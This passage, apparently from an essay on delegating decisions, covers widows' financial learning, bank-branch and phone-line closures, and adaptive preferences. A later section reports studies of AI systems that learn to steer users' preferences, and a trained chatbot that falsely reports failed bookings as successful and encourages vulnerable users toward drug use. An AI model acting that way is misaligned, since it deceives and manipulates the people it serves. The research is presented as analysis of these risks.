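Hsu tested this on 224 couples from a 2008 survey of Americans aged 51 and over and their spouses. Both partners judged 24 statements on subjects such as compound interest, shares and tax, and said how sure they were. Wives scored 0.37 standard deviations below their husbands on average. The gap was about 0.04 standard deviations smaller for each year closer a couple was to the wife's expected widowhood.

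On average, these wives could expect to be widowed in 15 years, and at that rate an average gap would close in about nine. Hsu calculates that almost 80% of the wives would catch up with their husbands before the expected date. This is a projection, because Hsu tested each couple only once and couldn't observe anyone catching up. Husbands can also die earlier than expected. If an average wife lost her husband after seven years, she would still be 0.09 standard deviations behind.

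The gap could shrink because older husbands know less rather than because their wives have learned more. Hsu adjusted for scores on four tests of mental ability that tend to decline with age, and the pattern remained. It was also stronger among wives who weren't in charge of the money, while those who already were showed no clear gain, as one would expect if wives learn because they foresee having to take over. In another survey, the same women answered questions repeatedly between 2002 and 2010. As widowhood approached, they became more likely to follow the stock market and to give an estimate when asked about its prospects. These are crude signs of financial knowledge, but they show change within the same person.

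The evidence is mixed. *Cognitive Health, Household Financial Decision-Making, and Intrahousehold Financial Spillovers* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) cites recent research by Boyle and colleagues that found the gap between women's and men's financial literacy did not shrink with age. Hsu also accepts that widows as a group know very little about finance, and that a woman who catches up with her husband may still not know enough if he knew little himself.

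Hsu's results still count against the simplest version of the ratchet's third premise. Many of these wives had left the finances to their husbands for decades, and they apparently began to learn once they could see that the arrangement would end. But the survey also shows that delegation within a marriage is often incomplete. Over a third of respondents said that both partners made the big saving decisions, even though one of them knew more about the family's finances. A wife who takes part in such decisions has less to relearn than one who never sees a financial statement, even if her husband has most of the real authority.

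### Bills and credit after a death

Survivors' finances suffer after a partner's death. Moulton, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *How Does the Death of a Partner During the COVID-19 Pandemic Affect...*, used the credit records of about half a million people in Ohio aged 50 and over who lived with a probable partner. They followed one group for two years from the end of 2017 and another, largely overlapping group for two years from the end of 2019. Soon after the death, the survivor's credit score fell and payment problems became more common. Both effects lasted through the eight quarters studied.

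According to AARP, the average drop was 10 points, which is small on a scale of several hundred. But nearly a third of survivors lost 20 points or more, and they took two years on average to recover.

These figures reflect the loss of income after a death as well as lost skill. Moulton and colleagues cite research by Streeter in which widows' income, adjusted for household size, fell by almost 22% within two years. The drop in credit scores was largest and most consistent among people over 72 and in couples where neither partner worked, the groups least able to replace lost income by earning more.

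Some survivors have enough money but feel unable to deal with the paperwork. DiGiacomo, Lewis and colleagues (2015) repeatedly interviewed 21 Australian widows over 65 for *The business of death* and found that they faced a heavy administrative burden while grieving. *Financial challenges faced by recently widowed older adults*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes complaints from surviving spouses about attempts to collect credit card debt they didn't owe. Someone who never handled the accounts may find it hard to tell which demands to refuse.

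A better test of lost skill would compare survivors who had managed the money with survivors who hadn't, after a similar loss of income. If practice matters, those who had managed the money should miss fewer payments. Moulton and colleagues could only infer each partner's financial position from past earnings and credit histories, and that position is a poor guide to who paid the bills.

### When the delegate declines slowly

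Death leaves the surviving partner no option of carrying on as before, so widowhood can show whether people are able to take back a decision, but not whether they would choose to. Couples facing dementia can carry on as before, and often do so for too long. *Dementia Risk and Financial Decision Making by Older Households* (Hsu and Willis, 2013) followed older couples in which the partner who managed the money was losing mental ability. The other partner eventually took over, but often well after the first had started having trouble with money. According to the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, 80% of money managers who were approaching or experiencing dementia were still in charge.

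Couples did respond to a clear warning when they had a lot to lose. After a diagnosis of memory disease, couples who controlled their own retirement accounts were much more likely to change who managed their money than couples who lived on fixed incomes.

Waiting for a diagnosis can be expensive. Gresenz and colleagues linked credit reports and Medicare records from 2000 to 2017 for 7.9 million older Americans. People's credit deteriorated in the early stages of dementia, before doctors had diagnosed it. Their partners' credit deteriorated too, though by less.

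People with dementia had worse financial problems, and had them sooner, if they and their partner shared no credit account. A partner who shares an account may notice a missed payment and step in. Couples who share accounts may also differ in other ways, such as how much they talk about money, so opening a joint account wouldn't necessarily protect everyone. Gresenz and colleagues still recommend that older couples share information and oversee their accounts together before anything goes wrong.

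### Taking over or handing on

A widow who gives the finances to her son has changed delegates but hasn't taken the decisions back. Credit records can't show the difference, because a bill looks the same whoever pays it. Lynch expects many people to turn to financial advisers after a death or separation. Hsu points out that a widow who delegates again must be able to choose someone trustworthy and notice if they cheat her, which also takes some knowledge. The learning that Hsu found may therefore prepare women to supervise a new delegate as much as to decide for themselves.

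Divorce gives some evidence of what people choose once they are on their own. *Understanding the effects of marriage and divorce on financial investments*, which uses Danish register data, found that women put a larger share of their wealth into stocks after marrying and a smaller share after divorcing, while men did the opposite. Losing a partner's income would give both a reason to be more cautious, so it doesn't explain why men took more risk after divorce. The simplest explanation is that each moved back towards their own preference, which years of joint finances had not erased. The data don't show whether they chose the investments themselves or an adviser did.

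Little of this shows what happens when a household pays an outsider. Tharp expects people to lose financial knowledge if they hire an adviser to get rid of a chore, and to gain it if they follow the adviser's work closely, but calls this speculation and had no data to test it. An adviser may also take over less than a spouse does. Tharp cites work by Fallaw, Kruger and Grable that lists 280 tasks in running a household's finances, and argues that a family can't hand many of them entirely to a third party. A paid household manager who handles bills, repairs and bookings could take on more. But managers go on holiday and resign, and each absence gives the family some practice at these tasks and a reason to reconsider the arrangement.

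### How far an AI agent resembles a spouse

A spouse shares the consequences of a bad decision. A husband who forgets to insure the house may lose his own home, while an AI agent loses nothing and its provider may earn commission on the policy the agent chose. The evidence from couples therefore comes from delegates with an unusually strong motive to decide well, and people may have more reason to check an agent than a spouse.

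A spouse and an AI agent can both answer questions, though spouses share less information than one might think. *Information Spillovers within Couples* surveyed 2,200 middle-aged American couples about their future Social Security (state pension) benefits. The correlation between partners' beliefs about the same person's benefits was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. An agent can explain its decisions at any hour without getting defensive, but only if the homeowner asks.

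The largest difference between delegating to a spouse and delegating to an AI agent is that a spouse will die. Hsu cites life tables in which the wife is widowed in three-quarters of marriages that don't end in divorce. A wife can see her husband's death getting closer, even though she can't know the date. An AI agent has no life expectancy, and if its provider closes down, another agent can probably take over.

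Suppose the homeowner has a 2% chance each year of losing access to agents for good. By Hsu's formula, with the same values for β and δ, something she learns today is worth about 24% of what it would be worth at the moment she lost them. That share stays the same every year, whereas for a wife it rises as widowhood approaches. So if learning isn't worth the effort for the homeowner now, it won't be later unless she sees the loss coming.

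Her agent is also more likely to get worse slowly than to vanish, so a spouse's dementia is a closer parallel than a spouse's death. A fixed date for running her own affairs again would give her something to prepare for, but she could always postpone it.

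## The decline of services people can use directly

A homeowner with the skill and time to choose her own insurance can do so only if insurers still offer a direct channel, meaning a counter, phone line, form or website that a person can use without an AI agent. Whether insurers keep these channels depends less on her than on how many other people use them.

### Why a phone line closes

Suppose an insurer has 500,000 customers, and its phone line costs $1 million a year however many of them call. If the line closed, one in five of the customers who use it would leave, and the company would lose $100 a year in profit from each. Keeping the line is therefore worth $20 a year per phone customer, which covers its cost as long as at least 50,000 customers use it.

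Suppose that over several years, 95% of an insurer's 500,000 customers start dealing with it through AI agents. With only 25,000 customers left to use it, the phone line is worth $500,000, half of what it costs, so the insurer closes it. A fifth of those customers move to a company that still has a phone line. The other 20,000 have to use an agent too, including people who can compare policies themselves and would rather do so. Once every insurer has closed its phone line, customers can no longer avoid agents by switching companies.

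Each handover contributes a little to this, which is another case of Kahn's tyranny of small decisions. If callers shared the cost of the line equally, each would pay $2 a year when all 500,000 used it and $20 when 50,000 did. Each person who stopped calling would add a tiny fraction of a cent to every remaining caller's share. Together, the remaining callers would pay $2 more a year when the first person left and $20 more when someone left with 50,000 remaining, so later decisions do more harm than early ones.

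The break-even point can also rise as agents improve, because fewer phone customers would leave if the line closed. If only one in ten would leave, the line is worth $10 per user and needs 100,000 users to break even, so it could close while a fifth of all customers still relied on it.

Real phone lines can shrink before they close, as in the earlier example of an insurer that cuts staff when calls fall. But some systems have mostly fixed costs. According to Treasury News Network, Britain's cash machines, sorting centres and other cash infrastructure cost about £5 billion a year in 2019, and that cost barely fell as income declined.

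### Bank branches

Britain has lost about 15,000 bank branches since the 1980s, according to the independent Access to Banking Services Review, published in November 2026. The consumer organisation Which? (2026) counts 6,850 closures since January 2015, about 69% of the network. In 2022, 87% of people lived within three miles of a branch of one of the larger banks or building societies. By 2025 the figure was 79.6%, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026).

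Most people who stopped visiting branches use a banking app, which is also a direct channel and often a more convenient one, so they have not delegated anything. But the review estimates that more than three million British adults regularly rely on in-person services. Some of the evidence it received suggests that about 40% of consumers have been unable to use a local in-person service after cuts, and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed.

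Others turn to their families. Research cited by FIMC (2026) found that 11 million adults, almost one in five, help someone else with digital banking each year, and that branch closures are a key reason. A father who tells his daughter which bill to pay still makes the decision, but he now depends on her to carry it out, and she may gradually start deciding what to pay. The Access to Banking Services Review points out that such help also hides how many people still need a branch.

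These figures can't show that customers moving online caused the closures. *Bank Competition Amid Digital Disruption* (Jiang, Yu and Zhang, 2022) provides better evidence by using the gradual spread of 3G mobile networks across US counties, which made mobile banking practical. Something else might have both attracted 3G and driven out branches, so the paper also predicts the spread of 3G from lightning strikes, which slow network construction but should not otherwise affect banks.

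Counties had 1.4% fewer bank branches once 3G fully covered them. More than twice as many closed in counties with younger populations, so an older customer's chance of keeping her branch depended partly on her neighbours' ages. People under 45 became 24.9% less likely to have no bank account or to rely partly on services outside banks, while people over 45 became 12.6% more likely to do so. These are relative changes, and the absolute effect may be small. In Jiang and colleagues' model, the share of older households with no account rises by 0.15 percentage points.

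Closures can also stop. The number of US bank branches has risen for three quarters in a row, the first sustained rise in 17 years (Place, 2026, *In reversal, banks now open more branches than they close*). In Britain, NatWest has promised to spend £50 million on its branches and close no more until at least 2029, though for many customers this came late, after a thousand closures (Norman, 2026, *Natwest to pump £50m into branches after shuttering a thousand*).

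### Cash in Britain and Sweden

In 2019, Britain's Access to Cash Review warned that cash infrastructure could disappear while millions still needed it. People in Sweden had repeatedly told the reviewers that rebuilding it would be close to impossible. Poverty predicted dependence on cash better than age did, according to the BBC's *Pay by cash?*.

Britain then made access to cash a legal requirement. When a branch closes, LINK, which runs the cash machine network, can require a replacement for its cash services. This has led to 237 banking hubs, each shared by several banks. Together with more than 140 deposit services, they serve nearly a million customers a month, according to Cash Access UK, the banks' joint company. Which? quotes LINK's finding that cash use has halved since 2019, while the share of people with adequate access has stayed at just over 96%.

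In-person banking had no such protection, and access to it fell. The comparison is rough, because a cash machine is cheaper to run than a branch and the two figures use different standards. Still, it suggests that a law can keep a service available long after most people stop using it.

The British government now plans a similar law for in-person banking. In May 2026 it told Parliament that the long-term move to digital banking could not be reversed, and that customers' behaviour did not call for reversing it, according to a record on Parallel Parliament (2026). In November it accepted the review's central recommendation and promised to legislate, but there is no law yet. The planned law would not bring back the old network, and there is only about one hub for every 29 branches closed since 2015.

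Sweden gave up cash faster. Arvinson (2018) used answers from 741 merchants to predict that half of merchants would stop accepting cash by 2025, and suggested that Sweden might be practically cashless by 2023. Customers came close to this, with only 5% using cash for their latest purchase in a shop, according to *Payments Report 2026* (2026) from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. Merchants changed more slowly. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2024* (2024) cites a trade federation survey in which almost nine in ten merchants still took cash, although the survey covered only the federation's members. But half of the people the Riksbank surveyed in 2023 said a shop had refused their cash.

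Since July 1, 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies have had to accept cash again, according to SRF's *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen*. The law is fairly weak. It exempts shops without staff, lets others refuse payments of more than 25 coins, and sets no clear penalties. Some shops have said they will ignore it.

Sweden's rules are meant to include people who can't pay digitally and to give everyone a fallback if payment systems fail in a crisis. Cash has to be maintained to work as a fallback. The Riksbank reports that problems with cash machines in 2025 made cash much harder to get for several months. The insurer's phone line is a similar fallback, useful even to customers with agents on the day their agents stop working. Covering the line's $500,000 shortfall would cost those 475,000 customers about $1 a year each.

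### Public services that go online

When a public service such as the tax authority closes its counter or withdraws its paper form, people have no other provider to turn to, whereas bank customers can look for another bank with a branch.

Denmark has required residents to receive letters from public authorities digitally since 2014. People who can't manage this can apply for an exemption, which preserves a channel they can use directly. Anyone can also give a relative access to their digital mailbox, which makes it easier to rely on a delegate. This may suit an elderly mother who trusts her son, but it doesn't help someone who has nobody to ask. In Sweden, some people similarly can't pay bills digitally, and the Riksbank wants standard alternatives for them throughout the country.

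Governments can also set a minimum number of counters. Britain's Post Office must keep at least 11,500 branches and had 11,708 in February 2026, according to Booth (2026), in *Post office branches*. The Post Office must ensure that 99% of people live within three miles of a branch. But a branch can count towards the minimum even if it opens for only a few hours a week, and the government has since required at least half of all branches to be full-time and offer a full service.

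### What AI agents have changed so far

These closures happened because customers switched from counters to websites and apps that they operate themselves, not because of AI agents. Companies have only recently begun to adapt to customers who use agents. Insurers such as Kin and Buddy now build tools for agents, and in 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let agents pay by card. Other companies block agents, and Amazon was still among the retailers doing so in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

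Amazon also sued Perplexity, whose agent can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. A federal court temporarily banned the agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on August 4, according to InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The appeals court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The ruling concerned a temporary ban under an anti-hacking law, so it doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site work well for agents.

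Perplexity said Amazon's real objection to agents was that they don't look at its advertisements. If so, shops that earn money from advertising have a strong reason to keep websites that people want to visit.

No insurer or shop in these accounts has closed its website to people because customers' agents no longer need it. Such closures remain a forecast, and there are reasons to doubt it. Perplexity's agent uses the same pages as a human shopper, so its visits help to justify keeping them. If agents had a separate system, those pages would be an extra expense and harder to justify. But a website costs much less to run than a branch or a staffed phone line, so even a few thousand users might be enough to keep it open.

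### Rights to reach a human

Companies' own chatbots are a more immediate problem. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes consumers trapped in AI chat loops. In a 2024 survey by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 26% of consumers found it difficult or impossible to reach the right person to resolve a query. That figure covers all channels, so we can't tell from it how much of the difficulty is due to AI or how many companies have no human behind the chatbot.

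California has passed the most specific law. From January 1, 2027, companies that use customer service chatbots and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must connect customers who ask for a human to one within 15 minutes, or schedule a callback within one business day (Faisal, 2026, *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent*). A small insurer could still answer every question with AI.

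New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a person (Davy, 2026, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*). Shoppers in the European Union will soon have a right to ask for human help too, according to Wilson (2026, *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*).

A right to talk to a person is narrower than a right to do business without an AI agent. An insurer could put every caller through to a human within 15 minutes and still give quotes only to AI agents. A homeowner could then dispute a claim with a person but could not choose a policy herself.

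### How direct channels might survive

AI could keep some channels open by making them cheaper to run. If an AI system answered most calls and the insurer's phone line cost $200,000 a year instead of $1 million, the line would need only 10,000 users to stay open, and the remaining 25,000 would be enough. The homeowner could ask the insurer's AI about the insurer's policies and still choose for herself. She would have to remember that the AI, like the person who used to answer the phone, works for the insurer.

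This would work less well for the problems that most often send people to a branch, such as a death, suspected fraud or a power of attorney. A law requiring a human on every call would solve that but remove most of the saving. California's rule is a reasonable compromise because it requires a human only when the customer asks for one.

Companies may also keep direct channels to attract customers. Suppose four insurers each have 25,000 customers who want to phone. None has enough callers to justify a phone line, but if three close theirs, the fourth could attract enough of the 100,000 to make its line profitable. Those callers might have to pay more, though. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan found in *The Decline of Bank Branching* that US banks keep branches where depositors are less attentive to interest rates, because the banks can pay those depositors less. Jiang and colleagues similarly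 found that after 3G arrived, the banks that relied most on branches lowered their deposit rates and raised their loan rates.

The law can preserve a channel that the market doesn't, but someone has to pay for it. In an early version of their study, Jiang and colleagues simulated a limit on branch closures. In the simulation, banks raised prices to cover the cost, but consumers as a whole were better off because older savers valued branches so highly. In the version published in 2026, they instead emphasise paying to help older savers adopt digital banking, which they find is a cost-effective way to reduce the gap.

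With AI agents, these two policies would have opposite effects on people's ability to take decisions back. Helping people use agents would benefit those who find them difficult, but each person who accepted the help would be one fewer caller to the phone line. The help would also do nothing for a homeowner who can use an agent well but wants to choose her own insurance policy.

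## Preferences reshaped by the delegate

Even if insurers keep their phone lines open and the homeowner remembers how to compare policies, she may no longer want to do it herself. This change in preference is the other half of the ratchet argument's third premise.

Such a change also affects the number of take-backs, because the homeowner's standards determine whether she has a reason to take a decision back. If those standards shift while an agent chooses for her, a choice that would have annoyed her in the first year may suit her in the fifth, and the record would show a satisfied user with no reason to take it back.

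### Discovery, adjustment and steering

Suppose the homeowner lets an agent order her dinners, and a year later she is glad she no longer cooks. She may have discovered that she never cared about cooking and did it only because someone had to. She may have adjusted to her new routine and now value home cooking less because she no longer has any. Or the agent may have steered her, perhaps by reminding her about the washing-up whenever she thought of cooking.

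The philosopher Jon Elster described the second process in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference is one formed by adjusting to what one has or can get. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately learning to be content with what is possible. He also thought that adaptive preferences reverse more easily than preferences based on experience. If the fox could reach the grapes, it would probably want them again. Someone who has tried both city and country life, however, has better grounds for preferring one and is less likely to change their mind after moving.

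The homeowner could therefore test whether she likes cooking by doing it again, but a fair trial would have to last until she had regained some of her skill. If she hasn't cooked for five years, she will be slow and the food will be worse than it used to be. After only a week, she may conclude that she dislikes cooking when she is just out of practice.

### Tests for a sound change

Another philosopher, John Christman, looks at how a preference came about. In his 1991 article "Autonomy and Personal History", he argues that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to it. He also requires that she be able to think clearly about that process, without interference such as manipulation.

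Martha Nussbaum is more suspicious of contentment. In "Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options" (2001), she describes malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who seemed to feel no anger until a government programme taught them to expect better. Nussbaum therefore judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Her list of central capabilities includes bodily health and practical reason, the ability to reflect on and plan one's own life. She thinks people should have every capability on the list, but don't have to use them all. For example, someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who is starving, but is able to eat.

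Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 with "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences". He argues that many preferences formed by adjustment are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. For example, a sailor who moves inland and takes up cycling need not distrust her love of cycling just because she no longer lives near the sea.

All three would probably accept the homeowner's happiness about no longer cooking. She knows how the change came about and doesn't mind, she could still buy ingredients and learn to cook again, and she approves of the change when she thinks about it.

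The answer is less clear with a different agent, one that plans her holidays and offers only places it can book itself, so it never mentions guesthouses that take reservations by phone. After four years, she says she prefers hotels. On Christman's test, she would need to find out about the missing guesthouses and ask whether she minds. She might not mind if the agent left them out because it can't make phone calls, but she probably would if it did so because hotels pay it commission. The same preference can therefore pass or fail the test depending on why the agent narrowed her choices.

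Bruckner's test depends on what the homeowner knows when she appraises her preference. If everything she knows about places to stay comes from the agent, she may sincerely approve of a preference for hotels that she would drop after seeing one good guesthouse. Nussbaum would have little reason to worry about this preference, since nobody needs a guesthouse to live well. She would have more reason to worry if the agent also narrowed the homeowner's choices of doctors, jobs and friends, because people can't plan their lives well without knowing the main alternatives.

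Christman's test seems the most useful for AI agents, because it can detect a problem even when the result is pleasant. Its weakness is that the person judging the process has been changed by it. If the change is thorough enough, she might approve of the methods as well.

### How a system can gain by changing its user

An AI system can steer its users' preferences even if its designer doesn't want to manipulate anyone. A system trained to satisfy its users can raise its score by giving them what they want or by changing what they want into something easier to provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their reward function, which scores each thing an AI system might do, can change with the user's state of mind.

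In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them turns him into someone who wants more. He would score the system's actions as follows:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once influenced | −100 | 100 |

If the system always leaves Bob alone, it earns 10 points a round. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, it loses 100 points in the first round and earns 100 in every later one. Leaving him alone is ahead by 20 points to 0 after two rounds, but influencing him is ahead by 100 to 30 after three and by 800 to 100 after ten. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three rounds ahead.

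Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a similar goal. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob but could encourage clickbait, which gets clicks immediately but annoys people later. Scoring everything by the user's original preferences, on the other hand, can lock those preferences in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when he began, the system would have an incentive to keep him one.

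They also propose a cautious rule, which allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. This protects Bob, since his present self would score three rounds of conspiracy theories at −300 and three rounds of being left alone at 30. But the rule can also forbid welcome changes. In another example with the same numbers, an AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer and not of what happens to Bob, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart. Someone has to judge whether the preference changed in an acceptable way, and Christman's test is an attempt to do that.

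The homeowner's holiday agent would have a similar incentive if its developer trained it on her ratings over several years. It would score better if she came to prefer the hotels it can book over the guesthouses it can't. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for shifting people towards commercially or politically useful preferences and then appearing to serve their wishes.

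### What tests of AI systems have found

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would produce a system that acts on an incentive to steer people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to earn approval from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

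In another task, simulated users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, it learned to recognise these users and encourage them to give in, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety training did little to remove the behaviour. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

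These results show that training on approval can produce steering, but not how common it is in products. The model was small even by 2024 standards, other language models played the users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The simulated users also existed only within the conversation, so the experiment couldn't test whether their preferences changed permanently.

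More recent experiments with people have had mixed results. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about feminism. Two versions of the model argued for opposite positions, and a third was supposed to take no side. People who talked to the third also became more favourable to feminism. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found that giving a chatbot different personalities had no direct effect on how much 360 people donated to charity, though it did affect their mood and what they thought of the chatbot. Changing someone's opinion in one conversation is also much easier than changing what she wants from her holidays for years to come.

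The finding most relevant to Christman's test comes from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice tailored to the person receiving it. People whose advice drew on their personal context said they felt more influenced, but this awareness did not seem to help them resist. The study found no change in their other ratings of the AI. They may have noticed the influence and accepted it, or they may not have thought about it enough to object. *When History Overrides Intent* cites research in which users saw some manipulative chatbot behaviour as ordinary help. Good ratings therefore can't show that people would approve of how an agent has influenced them.

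### Care homes that rewarded dependence

People can also encourage dependence without being paid for it or intending to. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied how nursing home staff responded to residents. Barton, Baltes and Orzech observed 17 staff members and 36 residents as the residents got up, washed and dressed, and recorded what each person did next (*Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, 1980). *Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) also covered morning care.

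Staff tended to respond when residents acted dependently, for example by waiting for someone to dress them, and to ignore them when they managed alone. Waiting therefore brought residents help and some company. Baltes called this pattern a dependency-support script. *The dependency-support script in institutions* (Baltes and Wahl, 1992) later extended the research to older people living outside institutions. According to *The distinctiveness of human aging II*, a review of research on ageing, staff who assume that residents need care can create needs the residents didn't have.

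Observing how people respond to residents can't prove that the responses cause dependence, because frail residents both do less and need more help. But Barton and colleagues cite earlier findings that residents could become more or less dependent, depending partly on how others responded. A resident may also be making a sensible choice if needing help is the only way to get a conversation. She would then want to be dressed mainly because of how the home treats people who dress themselves.

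An AI agent can easily follow the same script. It replies promptly and warmly whenever the homeowner asks for help, and does nothing when she books her own train. It could also offer to take over each time it sees her start a task alone. Unlike a resident, she can usually get attention elsewhere, so the effect should be weaker for her than for someone who lives alone and talks mostly to the agent. A designer could reverse the script by making the agent respond warmly to what she does herself, though some users would find this patronising.

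### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how people hand their judgement to an AI system. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's own model, Claude, from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Under this definition, losing a skill or deferring to someone is not disempowering in itself. For example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation has lost nothing that matters to her values.

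Since a conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead to such a result. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary coding help, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
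|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

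In the cases involving values, people asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude often gave a definite verdict, and users rarely argued. Anthropic stresses that these users were not passively manipulated, because they asked for the verdicts. These cases look more like the nursing homes than like Bob's conspiracy theories.

A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which could lead to abuse but usually leads to treatment. A woman who asks Claude whether to forgive her sister may get advice that fits her values. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't track what people did next or whether their values changed.

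The rates are also approximate. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated severe would still count as within one level. If the AI wrongly applied the severe label for values to 1 in 5,000 conversations, about 40% of the conversations with that label would be false alarms. It could also have missed severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that the potential distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting having sent a message Claude wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 5 of every 10,000 conversations and signs of distorted actions in about 2. They found no signs of distorted values, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because people whose values have changed may not regret it, and any who do may never tell Claude.

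### How users rated these conversations

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when there were signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted, but below average when there were signs of distorted values or actions.

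Low ratings for conversations with distorted actions and values are unsurprising, because regret was often one of the signs researchers used to identify them. People who acted on Claude's advice and were happy with the result would mostly not have counted. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people like giving up their judgement at first and regret it later. The high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations could come from flattery, useful advice, or what Sharma and colleagues call a robust human desire to defer.

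A developer who rewarded thumbs up in training might get more of these conversations. Anthropic's usual training method seems less risky. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over someone's judgement, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times. They then picked the answers that scored best on a preference model, a program used in training to predict which answers people will prefer. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

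The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because different people were leaving ratings, or because people had become more willing to discuss personal problems. All of these conversations took place before personal agents such as Muse became popular. Someone who gets a script from a chatbot still has to send the message, which gives her a chance to reconsider that she may not have when an agent sends it for her.

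### Feeling more capable

In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day in 2025, and asked them to keep video diaries. Participants commonly said that AI had made them better able to shape their lives, for example by helping them write better emails, question a child's doctors or leave a bad relationship.

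These gains mattered more to them than mistakes did. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. After repeated messages that the work was nearly done, it failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her fulfil more of her potential and escape a religious cult.

Feeling in control may even make people more willing to rely on others. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* found that care home residents who experienced more autonomy were more willing to rely on staff and had greater wellbeing. However, Baltes's research shows that reliance on staff can also replace independence.

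The gains people reported to Beacock and colleagues may not all be real. A chatbot can make people feel more confident without making them more capable, and several participants feared that they were losing abilities. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains, while those with little confidence in their own judgement were more inclined to defer to the AI and blame themselves when it failed. The study, which Google funded, included only daily users, so it left out people who tried a chatbot, felt less capable and stopped.

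A participant who says that AI has changed her for the better would pass Bruckner's test and might pass Christman's. Applying Nussbaum's test would require finding out what she can now do with and without the chatbot.

### Mild despotism and the contented delegator

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville imagined a government that would rule people by looking after them. It would keep them safe, arrange their pleasures and manage their main concerns, until nothing remained but to "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". He described this power as mild and like a parent's, except that it would keep citizens in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. They would still vote, and would take comfort in having chosen their own guardians.

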